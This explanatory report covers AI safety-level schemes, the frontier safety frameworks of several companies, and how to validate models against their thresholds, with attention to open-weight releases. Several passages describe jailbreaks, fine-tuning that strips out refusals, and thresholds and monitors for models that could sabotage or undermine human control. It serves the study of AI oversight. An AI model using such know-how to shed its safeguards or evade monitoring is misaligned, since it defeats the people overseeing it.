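# Validating AI systems against safety levels, and the problem of open-weight releases

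## Safety levels, safeguards and open weights: the basics

A safety level is a grade that an AI developer gives a model based on the harm the model could enable or cause. The grade determines which safeguards the developer must have in place before training the model further, launching it to customers or publishing it. AI companies began adopting such schemes in 2023. Validating a model against a safety level means checking that the developer chose the right grade and that the safeguards are good enough for it.

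The first safety-level schemes came from companies that keep their strongest models on their own servers. Other companies publish models for anyone to download, which changes almost every part of validation. People who download a model can alter it, remove its safeguards and share the result, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### From pathogens to models

The idea of safety levels comes from microbiology, where laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels that match containment to the danger of the microbe. A CDC training lesson for laboratory staff gives a harmless strain of *E. coli* as an example for level 1, *Staphylococcus aureus* for level 2, the tuberculosis bacterium for level 3, and the Ebola and Marburg viruses for level 4. Each level adds controls to those of the level below. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department's preparedness office,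 lists the additions. A level 2 laboratory needs self-closing, self-locking doors and equipment to decontaminate waste. At level 3, staff do all experiments in safety cabinets or sealed enclosures, and air flows from the hallway into the laboratory. A level 4 laboratory occupies an isolated zone or a separate building, and in one of its two variants, staff wear air-supplied full-body suits and shower before leaving.

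The appropriate biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* gives the example of tuberculosis bacteria, which are far less dangerous to a worker in a sealed culture than when the worker breaks up a concentrated pellet of them with sound waves. Laboratories that assign levels by microbe alone overprotect some work and underprotect other work. The standard US manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, therefore makes a risk assessment of each protocol its core principle. It also stresses that it is advice, not regulation. Both points apply to AI, where the same model can run behind a filtered chat interface or on a stranger's computer.

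Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, applied the scheme to AI in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) cover only catastrophes, by which Anthropic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. A chess program or a language model from 2018 is at ASL-1 and needs no special measures. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous ability. For instance, it might offer information about bioweapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do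 so before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level has two sets of safeguards. Containment measures address the danger of someone merely possessing the model. At ASL-3, security must be strong enough that terrorists and hacker groups are unlikely to steal it and a state could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures address the model's use. They include red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous output from the model, and automatic detection of misuse.

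Anthropic itself pointed out the limits of the analogy. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs cover systems that nobody has built, so the company had to write rules for dangers it could only guess at. A developer also has to test a new model to discover what it can do, while a microbiologist can usually look up the properties of a known virus. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, asked his audience to imagine that each new car model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost.

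### The if-then rule

Anthropic gave up its ladder of escalating levels in a February 2026 rewrite, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By then, the rule behind the levels had spread through the industry. Under this rule, if a model passes a capability threshold, the developer must have certain named safeguards in place before going on.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a worked example. The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively so that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions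 should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

The rule appeals both to people who expect dangerous AI models soon, since they can expect the safeguards soon too, and to sceptics, who can suppose that the commitment will require little beyond the tests. It also sets out what a company must build and by when. But a company that declares a threshold crossed takes on expensive safeguards or even a pause, so it has a motive not to declare it. Williams and Freund report this incentive among Anthropic's own reasons for the rewrite. It is also a good reason to have someone outside the company check whether a threshold has been crossed.

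The check has to establish whether the model has reached the threshold and whether its safeguards meet the requirements for that level. Each question needs its own kind of test, and an evaluator who runs only one kind can be badly misled.

To determine a model's safety level, evaluators measure what it is able to do, regardless of what it refuses to do. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still know the answers, so it can still belong at a high level. Anthropic decided in 2023 that refusals have no bearing on whether a model is at ASL-3, because further training at less than 1% of the original training cost could almost certainly remove them. To test the safeguards, evaluators leave the refusals, filters and monitoring switched on while experts try to get past them, and the safeguards pass if the experts fail. A very capable model can therefore be deployed if its safeguards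 are strong enough.

Test results are sometimes inconclusive. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around its biology thresholds. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

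### Weights and the ways to release a model

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, the developer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error, repeating the process many times on thousands of chips. When someone uses the finished model, a computer converts their text into numbers and combines them with the weights to produce a reply, one word or word fragment at a time. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with the file and adequate hardware can run the model.

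Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but other people with access to the weights can use it to undo those refusals. Jailbreaks are patterns of dialogue that trick a model into breaking its rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, even if developers learned to make a model proof against jailbreaks, publishing the weights would let people get around the protection.

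With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other software can call the model. The developer can then place safeguards around the model as well as inside it. Anthropic (2026), in the public history of its policy, lists four layers that it planned in October 2024 for ASL-3 models:

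- access controls suited to each group of users;
- classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen requests and replies as they pass;
- slower monitoring that examines the replies more closely;
- procedures to detect new jailbreaks and respond to them quickly.

These are service-level guardrails. They run on the server, and a person who downloads the weights of a model receives none of them.

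In an open-weight release, the developer posts the model's weights for anyone to download. Developers can also keep a model in-house or choose one of several arrangements in between.

| Form of access | What people outside can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything, including deleting the model |
| Vetted access | Selected users send requests, sometimes under looser filters | Check identities, keep logs, end access |
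| Public hosted access | Anyone with an account sends requests | Filter, monitor, ban users, repair faults, withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train their own variant on the developer's servers | Screen the training data, test the variant, switch it off |
| Restricted download | Approved recipients hold the weights under an agreement | Enforce the agreement, but not control the copies by technical means |
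| Open-weight release | Anyone runs, modifies and republishes the model | Enforce the licence where it can, and publish a newer version |

In a staged release, a developer moves down this table in steps and decides at each one whether to continue. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, the developer can restrict it the same day. But the developer cannot undo a release in the last rows.

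"Open-weight" is usually a more accurate term for downloadable models than "open source", which news reports often use. Open-source software lets anyone read, change and share its source code, the form in which programmers write a program. Weights are closer to the finished program. People can run and modify them, but cannot tell from them what data the developer used, or repeat the training. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data private, and some attach licences that restrict use. Withholding the data and code does little for safety, however, because people need only the weights to run the model and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

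The main problem with the biosafety analogy is that biosafety levels assume containment. Cabinets, inward airflow and suits keep the microbe in, and containment gets stricter as the level rises. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and the developer cannot take them back. Publication is therefore incompatible with Anthropic's ASL-3 requirement to guard the weights against theft by terrorists. The deployment measures are also hard to meet. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for red-teaming every form of release, and the company conceded that the tests might be "difficult or impossible" for an ASL-3 model with published weights to pass. The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on protections built into the weights and on its one decision about whether to release them.

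### What the company frameworks have in common

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023 and has compared them since. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. The companies use different terms, such as "High" and "Critical" thresholds at OpenAI and "Critical Capability Levels" at Google DeepMind. METR looked for nine elements in each policy.

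| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards | 9 |
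| Conditions for halting development | When to stop work on such a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that bring out the most the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How and when to revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, but METR found capability thresholds, which determine when safeguards are required, in all but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Commitments to elicitation were the rarest element. This is a serious gap, because a developer that doesn't try hard to draw out a model's full capabilities will assign it too low a safety level. In its March 2025 edition, which covered the same twelve companies, METR had counted slightly fewer commitments on deployment safeguards, halting and accountability. It also noted that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable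 level" of risk is, although the frameworks aim to keep risk acceptable.

Some of these elements stop working once a model's weights are released. Protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose, the developer can no longer keep a promise to halt deployment, and policy updates cannot affect copies that people have already downloaded.

METR's count covers only whether an element is present, and assessments of quality have been harsher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and the best received about a third of the available marks. Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have since issued fuller versions, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

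The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since built on them. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

Sixteen companies promised to produce safety frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six of the twenty that had yet to produce one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. All but Inflection are known for open-weight models. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer that publishes its weights, issued a policy with three risk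 tiers in December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

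## Drawing the levels: what to measure and where to set thresholds

A developer that draws up safety levels has to decide which harms to track, what defines a level, how many levels to have and what each one requires. These choices limit what a validator can later establish. If a threshold is vague, two careful evaluators can run the same tests and place the same model at different levels.

### Which harms to track

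OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the model's ability to the harm;
- measurable: evaluators can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm;
- severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
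- net new: nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or have no feasible way to stop it.

On this basis OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It put nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list for further research. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European rules, that it cannot fully study the nuclear danger, partly because the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified. The measurability condition can therefore keep a grave risk off the main list because a private company cannot test for it.

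Other developers have chosen different harms. The table compares OpenAI's list with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | One critical level, one lower tracked level |
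| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Under research | Same levels as chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | One critical level |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | None | None | One critical level, still exploratory |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two critical levels |
| Models that act against their operators | One threshold | Under research | One tracked level |

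The sharpest disagreement is over cyberattacks. Anthropic has no threshold for them, while OpenAI has placed a model at its highest level because of the model's cyber abilities. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the policy institute GovAI, found no explanation for Anthropic's choice in the February 2026 rewrite, but guessed that the company no longer expects cyberattacks to reach catastrophic scale. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 risk assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz understood that argument but still found the omission odd.

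Each company also has to specify the baseline it compares a model with. Almost any model appears to add little risk compared with one released a few months earlier, so a baseline that is updated as new models come out could let risk climb in small steps without any model crossing a threshold. OpenAI measures help with weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best models of 2023. A developer can also set a level by comparing a new model with existing ones, but that measures the marginal risk of a release, not the danger of the model itself.

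### Three ways to define a level

Most thresholds describe an ability. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. For weapons, a model reaches the CCL if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what they could get without the model.

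Evaluators can test a model's abilities before anyone is harmed. Those abilities stay in the weights no matter who runs them, so capability thresholds make as much sense for downloadable models as for hosted ones. But the companies attach no numbers to words like "significantly" and "meaningful". If a model raised a novice's chance of completing a difficult laboratory procedure from 5% to 12%, one evaluator could reasonably call that meaningful because the chance more than doubled, while another could dismiss it because the novice would still usually fail.

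A developer can instead define danger by the size of the harm. OpenAI's Governance Framework does this, and its definition of systemic risk includes the chance that a model plays a material part in a single incident with "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses". This threshold is far lower than the thousands of casualties in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges the mismatch, explaining that the Governance Framework follows legal definitions and that the company is free to use others for its internal work. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

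A harm threshold puts very different dangers on a common scale and covers routes to disaster that nobody thought to list. But investigators can count deaths and estimate losses only after an incident. Before release, an evaluator has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, how many would succeed and how well society would respond, and there is little data for most of these estimates.

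OpenAI's own scheme shows how hard it is to define safety levels without referring to capabilities. The company sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), and defines the tiers by what a model can do. Tier 2 for weapons is almost word for word the High threshold of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses the figure of 50 deaths to help decide which risks are in scope, then assigns models to tiers by capability. It has no tiers for manipulation because it thinks monitoring after launch will work better than testing beforehand, but a developer who publishes the weights can't rely on that monitoring.

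Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe used figures, but the company has since moved away from them. It now uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. This leaves room for judgement about unprecedented events, but gives an outside validator less to check.

Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, take another outcome-based approach in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now at version 2.0. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of it. The lines create three zones. Developers can routinely deploy a green-zone model while monitoring it. A yellow-zone model calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red-zone model for suspending deployment, development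 or both. To place a model, an evaluator considers the environment it will run in, the people or systems that might cause harm, and the abilities that would enable them to do so.

This design suits open-weight models better than a pure capability threshold, since publishing the weights changes the environment and widens the set of people who might misuse the model. The evaluator can therefore count publication as a change in the risk even though the model's abilities haven't changed. But the design requires a lot of threat modelling. When Shanghai AI Lab applied the first version of the framework to recent models in July 2025, it found that none had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it said that firmer claims would need more detailed analysis.

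### How many levels to have

A developer that uses few levels has fewer thresholds to define and justify, but each step up is large and expensive. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, for example by making cyberattacks more frequent. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). They cover abilities that could do significant but not severe harm, and they require proportionately lighter measures. The company kept its older alert thresholds, which signal that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. TCLs differ in that they mark dangers that deserve attention in their own right.

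In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomed the tracked levels because they make the company act before a risk becomes severe. But the reviewer pointed out that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google DeepMind does not explain where one ends and the other begins. The other tracked level is similarly unclear. A model reaches it when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The reviewer thought this was perhaps the most important tracked level to get right, but could not tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

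Developers also need a safety margin below each threshold, because models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 after finding that one set of its evaluations was not designed to establish the buffer, and that nobody could predict abilities well enough to choose the right size. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds as its margin and can adjust them if progress speeds up.

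OpenAI sets its margin through the burden of proof. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. This is probably the most useful of the three margins for a validator, since it settles in advance what happens when tests are inconclusive. But it depends on the developer admitting that it cannot rule out a crossing.

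### What each level triggers

At OpenAI, a model rated High needs strong security during development. If the danger is biological, chemical or cyber, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before outside customers get access. At Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security good enough for that level, which it had not yet done when it wrote the rule.

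The rule became relevant when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights, and monitors that read Astra's reasoning and can interrupt risky actions. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements.

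By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It prepared to release the model with stronger safeguards. Meanwhile, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a leading model. It was still working on a framework to codify this.

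OpenAI did act quickly on its threshold, before release. But it had left the requirements for the top level blank, so it had to write them when its model was finished or nearly finished and competitors were close behind. A validator should treat an empty top level as a gap in the scheme, even if the word "halt" sounds strict.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each CCL. It uses a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, that runs from SL1 to SL5. At higher levels, the developer can keep out more capable thieves.

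| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
| Cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and adaptation can limit the harm |
| Manipulation | 2+ | Harm builds slowly and society can defend itself |
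| AI research substantially accelerated | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models |
| AI research fully automated | 4 | A thief with enough computers could reach far more dangerous abilities in a short time |

The company created Level 2+ by adding measures such as background checks and round-the-clock response teams to RAND's second level, to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. For a public launch, a model at a CCL also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of residual risk but no safety case.

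Google DeepMind can set aside the recommended security if it judges, in each case, that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, so the level does not in itself prevent publication. The company recognises that publication may let people remove any safeguard trained into the model, but it sets no test for deciding whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

### One biological threat under each definition

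The table shows where three hypothetical models would fall. The least capable can guide a biology graduate through making and releasing a known pathogen dangerous enough to cause a deadly epidemic.

| What the model can do | Anthropic | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Governance Framework | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide a biology graduate through making and releasing the known pathogen | Non-novel weapons threshold | High | Tier 2 | Weapons CCL |
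| Operate laboratory equipment to make the same pathogen, a legally regulated one, with no human help | Non-novel weapons threshold | Critical | Tier 3 | Weapons CCL |
| Replace a rare specialist, so that a well-funded team can design a new pandemic agent | Novel weapons threshold | Critical | Tier 3 | Weapons CCL, the only one there is |

The companies mostly agree on the first model but disagree about the second. OpenAI counts full automation of the work as Critical even for a known agent, so it would have to halt development until adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic would still class the pathogen as known, so the model would need the protections the company already has. Google DeepMind would ask for Level 2+ security and a safety case in all three rows.

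Small differences in wording can also change how a model is classified. Anthropic's threshold covers creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, whereas OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating one. A model that helped someone grow a pathogen but not spread it could meet OpenAI's threshold and fall below Anthropic's.

Suppose the model can help only with a crude chemical attack that might kill a hundred people. That attack would exceed the 50-death threshold in the Governance Framework but fall well short of what Anthropic calls a catastrophe. Google DeepMind would probably count it as significant harm and put the model at the tracked level. The model's level under the Preparedness Framework is unclear. The model helps novices create a known chemical threat, as the High threshold requires, but the harm is far below what OpenAI calls severe.

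An evaluator using red and yellow lines would have to know how people will access a model before placing it. A model behind filters and identity checks might belong in the yellow zone. If its weights were published, people who intend an attack could get the same model and use its full abilities without restriction, so the case for red would be much stronger. A harm estimate would rise for the same reason. The capability levels in the table would not change, but the developer could no longer provide the safeguards they require.

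Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted users, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but could not functionally replace rare experts. That puts the model in the first row for Anthropic, and very probably at High under OpenAI's wording.

### Why Anthropic gave up its ladder

Anthropic has more experience running such a scheme than any other company, but it could not tell whether models had crossed the lower thresholds or see how to meet the requirements of the higher ones.

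Anthropic faced similar ambiguity over AI research. Until February 2026 it had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

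Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. But its results were too uncertain to make a strong case, and US politics had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable expense in May 2025, but doubted that it could do the same for higher levels. RAND describes SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber forces, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but concluded that this would defeat their purpose.

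The company's main argument for the rewrite was that no developer controls the total risk. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on leading models. The argument applies especially to open weights, because a company can spend heavily on guarding its own model and a competitor can still publish the weights of a similarly capable one.

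### What version 3.0 changed

The rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main changes were these:

| Subject | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe without measures that keep risk acceptable | A plan for the company, and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Higher ASL standards, largely undefined | A "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely |
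| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological only, divided into known and novel weapons |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One, close to the higher of the old two |
| Models that act against their operators | No separate category | A threshold for models with extensive access to sensitive assets |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

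Anthropic commits to the company plan whatever its competitors do. For known weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For novel weapons, it will extend such protections to more kinds of use. Only the industry recommendations include security at about RAND's SL4, which would resist theft by states, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

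Anthropic promises more in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with models that capable can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. If just one competitor introduces a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

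The ASLs now have a smaller role. Anthropic had already changed the term's meaning in October 2024, from models to sets of safeguards. It now uses ASL-2 and ASL-3 to describe the protections on its existing models, as in its first Risk Report, but defines no new levels for the future because it considers fixed lists of controls too rigid. A strong argument can cover new attacks and defences, but people will disagree about what makes an argument strong. Anthropic concedes this and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

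Four revisions followed within five months. Most of the effort went into the threshold for automated AI research. A model now reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. The company interprets dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling researchers' output may increase the rate of progress by much less.

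Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one. The gains multiply, so that year's total would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

In version 3.4, of July 2026, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they contributed a great deal to research while other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and acknowledged that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. OpenAI's includes achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company can confirm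 a condition like that only after the acceleration has begun.

The other revisions were smaller. In April, Anthropic stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May, it reworded the threshold for novel weapons to match the threat more closely. Since July, it has had to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Before that, all staff with regular clearance could read them.

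### The dispute over the rewrite

Critics objected most to the removal of the pause. Anthropic had called the earlier policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many people took that to mean it would stop if it lacked them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

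The old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed to such language and to the company's freedom to revise the policy in his personal defence of the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was making a commitment it couldn't back out of. Williams and Freund add that the company failed to correct this impression, so it is responsible for some of the lost trust.

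Williams and Freund were rather negative at first. They still think that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risk. Breaking a public promise to stop attracts scrutiny, and perhaps regulators, in a way that publishing a report admitting high risk and carrying on will not. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own without offering anything in return.

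They came to support the rewrite after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept and honoured the promise, and fallen behind less careful developers. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a motive to play down how much risk its models added. They thought it better to drop the promise openly and add new reports and goals, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep commitments it will not follow.

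That is a good argument against a false promise, but it does not show that the new commitments are strong enough. Williams and Freund suggest several that Anthropic could have made without much sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. The rewrite also makes a validator's job harder. Under the old design, an outsider could compare a threshold with a list of required controls and see what was missing, but now they have to judge an argument that the company wrote about itself. Anthropic must submit a Risk Report to external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk.

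The first outside review suggests that such scrutiny is worth having. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's case in the February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

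## Finding out which level a model has reached

Evaluators can't safely let someone attempt a catastrophe to test whether a model would enable it, so they identify the abilities an attacker would need from the model, test for them with safer tasks, and compare the results with what people can do. The developer then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

### From a threat to a test

The work has six steps:

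1. Write a threat model: who might cause the harm, by what route, and what they could do without the model.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the steps at which such people usually fail.
3. Choose proxy tests, which are safe tasks that call for the same abilities as those steps.
4. Elicit the model's best performance on the tests.
5. Give people the same tests to get a baseline.
6. Decide on the level, allowing for the uncertainty in the earlier steps.

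OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, follows these steps for biological weapons. At the High threshold, the threat is a novice trying to make a known agent. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices fail mainly in the laboratory, because they lack tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing the work) and cannot tell what went wrong. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory problems.

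| Test | Expert line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the expert line is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. On the others, it is roughly the score that only a fifth of the experts beat. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra passed the line on three of the four tests, and the company treated the model as High.

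Whether Astra reached the threshold for tacit knowledge depended on how its refusals were scored. Its raw score was equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and the threshold was 48, or 80%, so a validator who saw only that score would put Astra below the threshold. Astra fully or partly declined to answer another 16 questions, and OpenAI counted those as correct to get an upper bound of 54. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its scores instead. Under that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%.

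The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic used the same kind of virology test for Claude Opus 4 but set its threshold at the experts' average of 22.1%. A model that scored 25% would be above Anthropic's threshold and below OpenAI's.

Evaluators can also pick the wrong bottleneck. Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, but some suggested that people overstate it as a barrier. If those experts are right, a model that did badly on laboratory troubleshooting could still be dangerous.

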